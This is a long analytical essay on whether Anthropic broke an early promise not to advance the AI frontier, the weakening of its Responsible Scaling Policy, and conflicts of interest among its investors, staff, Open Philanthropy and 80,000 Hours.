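In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that it outperformed its peers on most of the common benchmarks. Whether Opus meaningfully advanced the frontier is debatable. Its scores on a set of graduate-level science questions impressed people, and many programmers preferred it. But its main competitor, GPT-4, was a year old, and Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that a newer version of GPT-4 did better than the figures in its comparison. On one independent test of newspaper word puzzles, GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 and Opus 27.3. One user wrote that Opus did not substantially advance the frontier, but decided after using it for a full day that it had advanced it at least a little.

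Later releases settled the matter. By April 2026 Mowshowitz considered Anthropic's models "very clearly the frontier".

Several employees denied that there had ever been a commitment. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, wrote that before he joined he had understood the strategy as thinking carefully about releases and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety. In the comments on *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a post defending the launch, he added that he had talked regularly to senior staff for years and had heard of the supposed promise only once, third-hand. He blamed an honest miscommunication that became distorted as people repeated it. Another participant replied that a different Anthropic employee had confidently called belief in the promise widespread in 2022, the year before Hubinger joined. Hubinger said he knew about that conversation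 and that the description was inaccurate. At a social event, other staff said that holding back had been the de facto strategy for a time but never a commitment.

The post argued that the release was good for safety whatever Anthropic had said earlier. Its reasoning was that investors can expect high prices from a company with a monopoly on the best AI and will pay accordingly, whereas two or three equal competitors will hold each other's prices down and attract less money. In its example, either OpenAI raises X billion dollars alone, or OpenAI and Anthropic raise a third of X each. The logic is sound for a market of fixed size. As a forecast it now looks weak, since the advocate Nathan Calvin put Anthropic's own computing deals at $500 billion by autumn 2026, though nobody can observe what a monopolist would have raised.

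### Misunderstanding, change of mind or deceit

One LessWrong user suggested several explanations for why Anthropic's actions differed from what Moskovitz and Gwern had heard. Each explanation, if true, would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Records that would support it |
|---|---|
| The listeners took a general attitude for a commitment | Notes of the meetings in which Amodei spoke only of current intentions |
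| Amodei explained himself badly | Investors who left similar meetings with conflicting accounts, and attempts to correct them |
| Amodei meant it and changed his mind | Plans from 2022 to hold back releases, and a later decision to drop them |
| Amodei chose words that reassured without binding | Messages showing that he knew how investors understood him and was content with it |
| Amodei lied | Plans from the same months to release the best model Anthropic could build |

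The list also included the possibility that Amodei was deceiving himself, which documents are unlikely to prove. None of these records is public. A lawsuit made the dispute over OpenAI's early history much clearer by exposing its founders' emails, but there has been no comparable disclosure here.

Hubinger's game-of-telephone explanation may account for why the rumour spread, but not for the reports from Moskovitz and Gwern, who both talked to Amodei himself. Their reports agree on the main point, that Anthropic would not be first to release something better. This agreement makes a simple mishearing less likely, although Gwern spoke up only after Moskovitz had, so the two reports are not fully independent. Both could also have heard a firm statement of current strategy and remembered it as a pledge.

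Anthropic's behaviour in 2022 suggests that Amodei meant what he said. The company trained the first version of Claude that spring and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude only after the gap between Claude and public models had narrowed. Holding back a chatbot in the year ChatGPT came out was expensive. Amodei said on another podcast in 2023 that Anthropic had not caused the sudden acceleration, but that once the ecosystem had changed, "we did a lot of things to stay on the frontier".

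The best evidence for deceit is a pitch to investors that leaked in April 2023. In it Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Some critics concluded that Amodei must have misled either those investors or the earlier ones. Gwern disagreed, arguing that two companies could hold such a lead without releasing their best work. He reasoned that a newcomer would have to spend perhaps $10 billion to challenge them, and they could respond by cutting prices or releasing the better model they had held back. The timing also weakens the critics' inference, since the pitch came about six months after Gwern's conversation and after ChatGPT had transformed the market.

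This evidence best fits the view that Anthropic really intended not to push the frontier, but stated that intention too firmly and abandoned it in the rush that followed ChatGPT. That does not clear Anthropic. Whatever Amodei meant in 2022, the company knew by March 2024 that one of its first investors believed it had made a commitment, and that other people had worked there or supported it partly for that reason. A short public statement would have corrected them. Months later, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* still criticized Anthropic for not clarifying its position.

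Amodei has since been much more open about wanting to lead. In a reply to Calvin in autumn 2026, which Mowshowitz reprinted in full, he wrote that Anthropic's effort to raise the whole industry's standards is "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier, and called this a lesson he had learned repeatedly. He added that Anthropic had a new class of models, called Mythos, in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when its safeguards against cyberattacks were stronger. He thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months. Delaying a release is a sacrifice, but it is a different policy from waiting for another company to go first.

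### Ellen's and Samin's critiques

Two long essays from 2025 include the frontier promise in a wider case against Anthropic. In one, Remmelt Ellen, who has supported research teams at a training programme called AI Safety Camp, argues that the harm began before the company existed. Amodei and several others who later founded Anthropic led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. For GPT-3, Amodei wanted to use 10,000 of the best available chips at once, when people considered a few dozen a lot. The group also published papers showing how reliably models improve with scale, and competitors could learn from them what to pursue. Ellen calls the group "moderate accelerationists" and guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later.

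He rejects the reasons usually given for this work. Against the claim that progress was inevitable, he points out that Google's executives declined to invest heavily in language models even after GPT-3, until ChatGPT alarmed them. He also argues that any plan to get ahead and then take time over safety failed when OpenAI quickly sold access to GPT-3. In Ellen's view, founding Anthropic repeated the mistake. He grants that Anthropic has released models less recklessly than OpenAI, but still considers it reckless.

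An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 rejected the essay outright. They thought that many of its factual claims were wrong and that two of the people it relied on, the journalist Karen Hao and the physicist Max Tegmark, were unreliable about Anthropic. They also disagreed with the essay about whether the company had published important safety research and whether commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy. The employee had written down conditions for quitting, and said they would have resigned and spoken out years ago if they had agreed with the essay. Their reply deserves some weight because they had inside knowledge and had decided in advance not to count salary or pledged donations as a reason to stay. But it was brief and identified no particular error, so an outsider cannot use it to correct Ellen's account.

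Another reader objected that if everyone who worries about AI avoids frontier companies, the main result is that less worried people build it slightly later. Ellen's argument holds only if the delay is large. His evidence that a few people made a difference is fairly good for GPT-3, which had no close rival, but weaker for Anthropic, which entered a field that OpenAI had already opened.

Samin's essay is more about honesty. He describes Anthropic lobbying against parts of SB 1047, a 2024 California safety bill, including any enforcement before a catastrophe. By his count, Anthropic asked for nine amendments and got five in full and three in part, but still did not formally support the bill. He also describes severance agreements that barred departing staff from criticising the company or disclosing that they had agreed not to. A co-founder said some agreements had been unclear about this,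 but Neel Nanda, who had signed one, confirmed that his was explicit. This charge is the best documented in the essay. Many of the others rely on anonymous sources, and Samin, who thinks building more capable AI may well destroy everything he cares about, tends to choose the worst interpretation. He still considers the other frontier companies worse than Anthropic.

### The commitment to pause

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had raised the frontier promise with many Anthropic employees. He says almost all of them contrasted any vague promise about the frontier with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which they called an explicit commitment that he should hold Anthropic to.

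Anthropic first published the policy in September 2023, committing to test its models for dangerous abilities, such as substantially helping someone trying to make a biological weapon. If a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft, and it would pause training or delay the release if those were not ready. By the second version, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor was crossing a threshold without equivalent safeguards, but required it to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

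Samin's essay shows that the policy was loosening well before its third version. Anthropic had said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but later removed this without announcing it. It also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level of danger before training models at the level below. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, it stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. Anthropic recorded the last two changes in its changelog, though it was late in recording the one about tests. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a 2025 article about the missing tests, needed a correction because a marked-up copy of the policy on Anthropic's website did discuss them.

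Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis, notes that Anthropic had previously presented some of those measures as its own commitments. Anthropic did promise to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse.

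It gave several reasons for the change:

- If one developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do research on the best models.
- Tests of dangerous abilities have turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it cannot show that the risk is low, but it cannot show that the risk is high either. That makes it hard to persuade anyone else to act.
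- The US government has become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.
- One company may be unable to meet the strictest requirements at all. A RAND report describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

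Anthropic's old default was to stop unless a competitor's recklessness made stopping pointless. Now it will delay in only two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, and then only until it loses its lead. The other is when all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. Neither is likely in a close race, so in practice Anthropic has given up the commitment that mattered most to its critics. The July 2026 version keeps an appendix of commitments about competitors.

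Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic in January 2025, led the rewriting of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. He wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards and to give regulators something to copy, and he credits the old policy with making Claude much harder to trick into helping with weapons. But he expected that models might reach the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to meet the security requirements in time without stopping, possibly for years. He thought staff were under pressure to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. He accepts that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself, and writes that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

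Karnofsky asked for specific examples of people who had relied on the promise, and said he had seen few. In the best-known one, Hubinger had earlier told a critic that the conditions under which Anthropic "commits to pausing" were very clear. Hubinger says he meant only that the policy set clear conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them. That is a strained reading of "commits". Anthropic's summary of the October 2024 version of the policy also refers to "our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

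*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* had already argued that even the earlier policy did not strictly require a pause, that Anthropic would probably not pause in practice, and that it had misled the safety community about this. If so, version 3 changed Anthropic's likely behaviour less than the headlines suggested, and the fault lay mostly in how staff had described the earlier policy. Habryka thinks that policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it, but that people who break promises should still be held to account. This seems fair. Announcing the change in advance was also better than ignoring the policy when it became inconvenient.

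Anthropic has moved towards its critics in one respect. Samin had complained that it never loudly asked for a worldwide slowdown. In June 2026 it called on the major AI companies to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public a few days earlier, at a valuation close to $1 trillion, according to the same article. The call is consistent with version 3, since Anthropic was asking the companies to slow or pause together.

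### Tallinn's defence and Wei Dai's refusal

Tallinn replied to Ellen's essay in 2025. He called it a fair criticism that a person who fears AI should not invest in it, and described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He gave three reasons for this policy. The first was that well-known AI founders raise money easily, so venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start if he had not. The second was that he gives more as his wealth grows. The third was that the world needs his giving more if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares are likely to do well.

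The first point is probably right about Anthropic's survival. Other companies founded by former OpenAI staff raised venture capital easily, and Tallinn thinks Anthropic might have got a better price from venture capitalists. But the venture capitalists he displaced could put their money into another AI company, so the total going into AI may still have risen. Tallinn also believes the founders did not want investors' desire for profit to shape their early strategy. If they passed up better terms for that reason, he and Moskovitz were giving them something other investors did not, perhaps freedom from commercial pressure or help with recruiting. Tallinn considers the help with recruiting plausible but unclear. Hoffman's argument about the OpenAI board seat, that an endorsement is worth more when the money is easy to replace, applies here too.

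Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans and its views on safety, or to take part in something he thought increased the danger. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. None of these reasons depends on whether his money would have made a difference, so Tallinn's point about venture capital does not rebut them.

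Tallinn had framed the criticism in terms of functional decision theory, under which people should choose as though they were also choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. A refusal by all worried investors might change a lot, even though a single investor's refusal changes little. Dai says he relied instead on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. He suspects that different people's decisions are too loosely connected for functional decision theory to apply.

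Tallinn largely concedes the point about signalling. He says it made him hesitate at the time and that he discussed it with Eliezer Yudkowsky before investing, but that the world in which he refused is not obviously better. His record on bias is encouraging. Two years after leading the round, he told a journalist that he was not sure Anthropic should be doing its work at all, which a captured investor would be unlikely to say. Still, bias could be making it harder for him to imagine that refusing would have been better, and he cannot easily check that himself.

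His argument about giving is the strongest of the three, especially the idea of holding an asset that pays out when the need is greatest. He could have got some of that protection from shares in a large listed technology company, without vouching for a new laboratory, though probably with a much smaller return. When asked, Dai said he did not regret missing a gain of about 350 times his money, which would have turned $1 million into $350 million for good causes. He finds it hard to identify people whose work he can trust not to do more harm than good, and had often regretted directing resources to others. Tallinn has a grantmaking process and a long list of groups he wants to fund, so the same shares were worth far more to his goals than to Dai's. Even he admits he is unsure whether the safety work he pays for outweighs the AI progress he has helped to finance, and says the question comes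 up repeatedly when his fund's advisers debate grants.

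## Open Philanthropy staff who joined Anthropic and the rules on conflicts of interest

Wei Dai feared that owning Anthropic shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. Anthropic employees have more reason to worry about this, and two of the most prominent came from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, its co-founder and former chief executive, joined Anthropic in January 2025. Joe Carlsmith, who had led a research team on AI risk, joined that November. Their moves are relevant to the accusations that safety funders judged friends and relatives and that they had money at stake.

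### Karnofsky's path to Anthropic

Karnofsky knew his wife, Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, before Open Philanthropy existed. Dustin Moskovitz has thanked her for luring Karnofsky to San Francisco for his first meeting with Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

Karnofsky oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI grants when Anthropic started in 2021 and for about two years afterward. In *Does Open Philanthropy have a public document regarding*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant called it "a big stretch" to see a conflict of interest in Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic, since the money did not go through Open Philanthropy. That is a fair answer about the investment, but it does not address the grants. These could help or hurt Anthropic without going to it, because Open Philanthropy was paying groups that might test the company's models, lobby for laws that would bind it,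 or train people it would hire. Apart from the 2017 grant to OpenAI, the critics in that discussion did not name a decision that Karnofsky's family tie might have changed.

Karnofsky moved away from grantmaking in stages. He took leave in March 2023 to work on safety standards for AI companies and stopped running Open Philanthropy that July, according to Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*. In April 2024 he left for Carnegie, an international affairs think tank. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) wrote that he no longer had much to do with grants and that any confusion about this was a serious problem, especially given his marriage. He stayed on the board "at least for the time being".

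Anthropic hired him nine months later without announcing it. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported the hire in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband to work on the company’s AI* in February 2025, after he updated his LinkedIn profile. His title was "member of technical staff", and his manager was Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer.

Karnofsky no longer sits on either of the two boards listed in Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*. He was already missing from Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, which predates the November 2025 name change, so he must have left the board in the year and a half after he went to Carnegie. There seems to be no public record of the date, or of any decisions he stepped aside from as a director. If he stayed into 2025, one of the funder's directors was working for Anthropic.

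Karnofsky's household also has a large financial interest. In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy to work on AI* (2023), he said that his wife had pledged 80 per cent of her Anthropic shares to charity, though not in a legally binding way, and none of her OpenAI shares. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* cites a Forbes estimate that each of Anthropic's co-founders owns about 1.8 per cent of the company. At its February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, a stake of that size is worth about $6.8 billion, and the fifth that she has not pledged would be worth about $1.4 billion.

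When Karnofsky went to Carnegie, the forum user Adam Scholl guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if the world paused AI development, and asked whether he was doing anything about it. Karnofsky replied that his wife had no immediate plan to sell or donate all her shares. He said the decision was hers, and that the shares carried important voting rights, so giving them up could affect how Anthropic was governed. He also thought giving them up would do little to reduce his conflict of interest, because nobody married to the president of an AI company could claim to be impartial.

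He is right that selling the shares would not make him impartial, but that is a better reason to keep him out of certain decisions than to keep the shares. At first he did limit his role. In 2023 he said he might only advise on safety standards, without formal powers, and that he often opened meetings by mentioning the marriage. The Carnegie Endowment disclosed the marriage and his financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI in his public biography. These disclosures let people who heard his arguments discount them as they saw fit.

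Karnofsky also said in 2024 that almost everything he advocated would, if anything, lower the value of the shares. That was plausible when he was urging AI companies to commit to pausing if their safeguards fell short, but it is much less plausible for his 2026 rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause. His reasons for the rewrite could persuade someone with no shares, but nobody can argue that this judgement is more credible because it went against his financial interest.

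### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy. His team examined the beliefs behind the organization's choice of causes, especially beliefs about how soon transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be, so his influence on grants was mostly indirect. He left on 31 October 2025 to help Anthropic design Claude's constitution, a document that sets out how the model should behave.

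Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, is unusually bleak about his new employer's business. He puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's entire future at 10 per cent or more, and thinks Anthropic itself could play an important part in that. He does not believe that Anthropic or anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He thinks the medical and economic benefits do not justify the risk, and that the only viable reason for a company to try is that somebody else might do it anyway. He also thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to try.

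Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A frontier company can study dangerous behaviour in the newest models, share its findings, set an example to the industry and argue for regulation with authority. He considers Anthropic unusually likely to do these things, and thinks they outweigh its contribution to the AI race. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but adds that this comparison must account for what the company's staff would otherwise be doing. He also distrusts any defence of Anthropic that relies on it making crippling commercial sacrifices.

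However, his decision does not depend on Anthropic being good for the world. He thinks a person can do good work inside a harmful organisation, although someone who joins one should by default expect to strengthen whatever it is already doing. He is also unsure how much his job will help, because most of the danger may come from AI systems that ignore their instructions, and better instructions would then achieve little. But he thinks the work suits his skills, and after years of writing about AI from a distance, he wants to see how a frontier company works.

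Some of Carlsmith's readers saw a tension between his warnings and his decision to join Anthropic. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier AI, called him a "sellout" in an interview with Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, and said "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." This goes too far, because a person can consistently want a law that stops every company and doubt that one company stopping alone would help. Carlsmith supports global restraint of that kind. He also says that Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race by itself, though he wishes he were more confident that it would.

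The weaker part of Carlsmith's argument is that many people could use it. He accepts that Anthropic may already employ too much of the safety community's talent, which can encourage groupthink and make people outside the company less willing to criticise it, and he says he is "mostly just biting the bullet" on adding to the problem. If a hundred researchers each decide that their work would be most useful at Anthropic, they may all be right, and the community may still end up with too few experts who are independent of the company.

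Carlsmith negotiated terms meant to protect his freedom to speak. He needs Anthropic's approval to publish anything specifically about his work there. Otherwise he can write what he likes, including about AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He will keep Anthropic's communications staff informally updated on what he plans to write about AI, and says that if he cannot write as he wants to, he will see that as a strong reason to leave. He showed his post to the communications staff before publishing it, and it still contains all of the criticisms above, which is some evidence that the arrangement works.

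### Whether safety staff should own shares

Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares. One of Carlsmith's readers asked why he was comfortable accepting them when his work might lead him to conclude that training or releasing a model was unsafe. The reader argued that someone in that position should not stand to lose a huge sum by saying so. Carlsmith had mentioned that he already owned shares in other AI companies, but the reader thought this mattered less because employees have more influence over their own company's value.

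The reader also argued that people are so bad at measuring the risks of AI that it will rarely be obvious when a company should stop, and that even honourable people rationalise when the facts are ambiguous. Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, described such a decision to an interviewer. He said he would want to stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If nobody could tell whether it was dangerous, he would ask what a pause could achieve, which he called "an inherently difficult political judgement". A large shareholding could easily sway such a judgement without the shareholder noticing.

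An Anthropic employee who owns shares in the company replied that the shares hardly affect their views. The employee had argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, and could not remember ever thinking about the shares while doing so. The employee thought that friends, colleagues and a secure, high-status job distort people's views far more. Another reader objected that people do not know everything that influences them, so failing to notice a bias is poor evidence of not having one. The employee agreed that this was a risk and that outsiders were entitled to remain sceptical.

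Promising to give the shares away addresses greed but not every kind of bias. One employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half of theirs to charity, the most that Anthropic will match. For relatively early employees, the company adds three dollars for every dollar they give, so someone with $10 million in shares could send $20 million to charity and keep $5 million. An altruist might care a great deal about that $20 million, which would shrink if the share price fell. Selling the shares would not entirely remove this bias. The employee who played down the effect of shares pointed out that colleagues with similar values hold vastly more and will give it to similar causes, so people who share those values want Anthropic to prosper whether or not they own any of it.

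Carlsmith accepted that the conflict of interest was real, particularly for a decision as large as leaving the race. He decided to take the shares for now, if he stays long enough for them to vest, and to keep thinking about whether to give them up. He said he wanted to be able to donate, but also wanted security, freedom to choose later work, help for his family and perhaps children.

He was less sure what the general rule should be. If Anthropic expected only its safety staff to refuse shares, those staff would take a very large pay cut, and some good researchers would choose capabilities work instead. One commenter said Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year, and shares make up a large part of total pay. Another thought owning shares might help someone who calls for caution inside the company, because they can tell colleagues that they would lose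 money too. With the public, having no stake is better, because outsiders find it hard to tell what is in a company's interest.

Carlsmith also raised the possibility of paying safety staff the same total amount in cash. This looks like the best option for people who assess risks, because it would remove their direct stake in the company without making safety work a worse job. But the company has to offer it, and a person on a large cash salary could still be afraid to make trouble.

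### How the conflict-of-interest policy works

A funder can't control what its former staff own, but it can decide who takes part in its grants. Coefficient Giving publishes a summary of its internal rules, which apply to everyone who works there. For grants they work as follows:

1. A conflict of interest is any actual or perceived conflict between someone's private interests and their duties at Coefficient. Staff who investigate or recommend grants must keep a list of relationships and financial interests that could overlap with their work. It covers relatives, partners, close friends, mentors, former employers and anyone who supports them financially.
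2. They update the list at least once a year.
3. The legal team reviews it and recommends what to do, after consulting senior managers and, where appropriate, the person concerned.
4. The mildest remedy is to tell the other people who approve the grant. A stronger one is to have an independent reviewer assess it. In the most serious cases the investigator steps aside altogether.
5. At the start of each investigation or renewal, the investigator makes sure that their manager and the other approvers know about the conflict and the remedy.

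How Coefficient handles a conflict depends on how strong it is, how biased the decision might be or appear, and whether a suitable replacement is available. Stepping aside is a last resort. Staff may be disciplined for hiding a conflict but never for reporting too much. Coefficient also discourages them from joining the boards of grantees and forbids them to trade in companies on a restricted list.

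An earlier version of the policy, from when the organisation was called Open Philanthropy, listed an employee married to an executive at a grantee as one example of a conflict. The current summary omits the example but still lists relatives. The old example would have described Karnofsky's position only if Anthropic had received a grant.

The procedure is also likely to work less well for the people at the top. The 2017 conflict over OpenAI involved the head of the organisation, and a legal team has difficulty making its own chief executive stand aside. Coefficient's leaders have other ties of this sort, which it does not hide. Tuna chairs both of its boards and also sits on the board of GiveWell, whose chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, sits on one of Coefficient's boards. Coefficient and Good Ventures have helped pay GiveWell's running costs. The public summary does not describe a separate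 procedure for directors or for the main donors.

### What Open Philanthropy stopped publishing

Outsiders cannot check how often staff recuse themselves. Open Philanthropy used to disclose personal ties in its published grant descriptions, as it did for OpenAI. Forum users have said that it stopped in August 2017, and its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* confirms this. Since then, staff have disclosed ties internally, and Open Philanthropy has generally not published them. It also removed most of the old disclosures from its website, keeping a few that people had already discussed elsewhere or that were important to the case for a grant.

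It gave two reasons: its view of what was useful to publish had changed, and some disclosures unnecessarily invaded the privacy of staff and grantees. The privacy concern is legitimate, since few people want an employer to announce whom they are dating, but it does not explain why the public should know nothing. Coefficient could report, without naming anybody, how many of its AI grants involved a disclosed tie to a frontier company and how often someone stepped aside.

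Other funders also limit what they reveal. The MacArthur Foundation's *Information Sharing* says that the foundation balances openness against privacy and confidentiality, much as Open Philanthropy does. But the foundation lists the findings of its evaluations, with its staff's reflections on them, among the things it makes available. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have released anything similar for the OpenAI grant.

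Foundations differ more in their rules on recusal. One participant in *Does Open Philanthropy have a public document regarding* said that other foundations whose policies were discussed there required employees with a conflict to take no part in decisions about the grant, and that Open Philanthropy did not. Open Philanthropy does not require this automatically, but its legal team can insist on it. Another participant quoted a stricter policy from the years when Open Philanthropy was part of GiveWell. That policy prohibited transactions in which board members or staff had a material conflict, and it judged whether a conflict was material by factors such as the size of the transaction and whether the interested person had voted on it.

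Open Philanthropy defends the looser approach by saying that its staff have deep experience and strong connections in their fields, so it would miss some of its best opportunities if it banned grants to people they know. That is a good argument against a ban, but a weaker one against always having somebody else make the decision, because the person with the connection could still give information to the colleague who decides.

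### When everyone has friends at the same company

Giving the decision to a colleague works well when one officer has a tie to one applicant. If the head of a charity is a grant investigator's sister, the investigator's list should show it and someone else can handle the application. In AI safety, the colleague may have friends at the same organization. Early in 2026, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, according to Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. The numbers suggest that it might be hard to find a reviewer who knows AI safety well and has no friends at Anthropic, though attending a conference does not make anyone biased.

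Under Coefficient's policy, the remedy for a conflict of interest depends partly on whether other reviewers are available. So when ties are common, Coefficient may choose a weaker remedy where a stronger one would be most useful. Reviewers from outside the community would help, perhaps people who have worked on drug or aviation regulation. They would know less about AI, but they could judge whether an application from one of Anthropic's critics was treated the same as one from its friends.

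Another weakness of the lists is that they start from possible overlap with an investigator's grants. Anthropic can gain or lose from a grant it didn't apply for, such as one that would fund a campaign to regulate the company. An investigator handling such a grant might not think to mention a close friend at Anthropic. The policy's definition of a conflict is broad enough to include the friendship, but the staff member or the legal team has to recognize that it applies.

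The policy also has a gap on future employers. Investigators must list their former employers, but companies they hope to join are covered only by a general heading for other interests. Carlsmith agreed terms with Anthropic before he announced his move. His work was mainly research, so the risk to any particular grant was probably small, but someone who approved grants on AI policy could hold similar job talks. Coefficient could require staff to report serious job talks with an AI company, and keep them away from grants that affect that company until the talks end.

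## 80,000 Hours and the advice to work at AI companies

80,000 Hours, named after the rough number of hours in a working life, is a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. It publishes career guides, produces a podcast, gives free one-to-one advice and runs a job board. For years it has pointed some of its readers towards jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and critics think this has helped the companies more than it has restrained them.

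Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' largest donor. It has supplied over £20 million of the roughly £45 million the organisation had received by January 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Our donors*. The true share is probably about two-thirds, because the grants Open Philanthropy listed between 2017 and 2025 total $39.4 million, or around £30 million. More than a quarter of that money was for marketing. Jaan Tallinn has given between £100,000 and £400,000. 80,000 Hours says it has never taken a company's donation in exchange for promotion. The critics below object to its advice but do not allege that a funder or a company dictated it.

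### Advice before the dispute

The June 2023 version of 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* said that many roles at these companies had high potential to reduce risk. The advice extended to jobs outside safety. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote that version, explained in February 2024 that the 80,000 Hours job board listed such jobs mainly because they could be the best next step for some readers. He meant that the jobs could build career capital, which is the skills, contacts and reputation that help someone do more good later.

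Remmelt Ellen, the critic of Anthropic, had complained to the 80,000 Hours staff in May 2023. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, he wrote that some of the listed jobs looked like lobbying or engineering support, and that applicants got no warning about the companies' risky behaviour. By his account, the staff removed one listing at the time and another nine months later, when he complained publicly. Otherwise, he said, they referred him to their articles.

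### The 2024 dispute over OpenAI

Several senior safety researchers left OpenAI in the spring of 2024. Some had belonged to its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI much more capable than people. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power but reportedly did not deliver it, and it dissolved the team after the resignations. It also emerged that OpenAI had used departing employees' shares to pressure them into signing agreements never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed.

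In a forum post on 3 July, *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024) argued that 80,000 Hours should stop advertising OpenAI's jobs altogether. The post cited the broken promise, the agreements, Helen Toner's account of how Sam Altman had treated the board, and warnings from former employees. Raemon accepted that a few people might do good inside OpenAI, but thought they would need a clear plan and an unusual ability to keep their own judgement under pressure, neither of which a public job board selects for. Raemon was less sure about removing Anthropic and DeepMind, where a strong disclaimer might be enough.

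Conor Barnes, who runs the board, replied within two hours. Barnes agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and no longer trusted it to put safety first, but said that the board recommended roles and did not endorse organisations. After the spring's news, 80,000 Hours had dropped OpenAI roles that were only loosely related to safety. It kept two kinds:

- Information security. Even if OpenAI was reckless, Barnes thought the world would be better off if nobody could steal its models.
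- Direct safety work. Barnes thought this was worth doing even if the researchers had little power inside the company.

The case for the security jobs is fairly convincing, and Raemon did not press the point. The safety jobs are harder to defend, because OpenAI decided what to call safety. Raemon guessed, with 60 per cent confidence, that one job advertised for an alignment researcher was really a capabilities job. Barnes relied on OpenAI's descriptions of its teams, which was odd, having just called the company manipulative. Barnes would reconsider if a team published no relevant safety research within about a year or if its stated goal moved away from safety. Those are sensible tests, but a new recruit could spend a year in the wrong job before the first test gave a result.

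Another participant, Elizabeth, asked who would benefit from the listings. Elizabeth argued that OpenAI was the most publicised AI company, so anyone suited to its safety teams would already know about them. The listing would mostly sway people who were hesitating, by lending the job some of 80,000 Hours' reputation. Elizabeth made an exception for security specialists, who might not have thought of OpenAI. Jeff Kaufman, who defended listing jobs at flawed employers in general, conceded that he could not think of anyone whose plans would improve from seeing OpenAI's safety jobs there. Barnes did not answer this point directly, and it is a good reason to have removed those jobs, whatever one thinks of the work itself.

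Much of the remaining argument was about whether listing a job endorses the employer. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought many readers would assume it did, and suggested listing the employers that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse separately from the others. Oliver Habryka liked the idea of separate sections, but also wanted blunt warnings about particular employers. He compared 80,000 Hours to a rating agency, which is useless if it cannot give bad ratings, and drafted a notice that likened taking a job at OpenAI to joining a tobacco company in the hope of reducing the harm.

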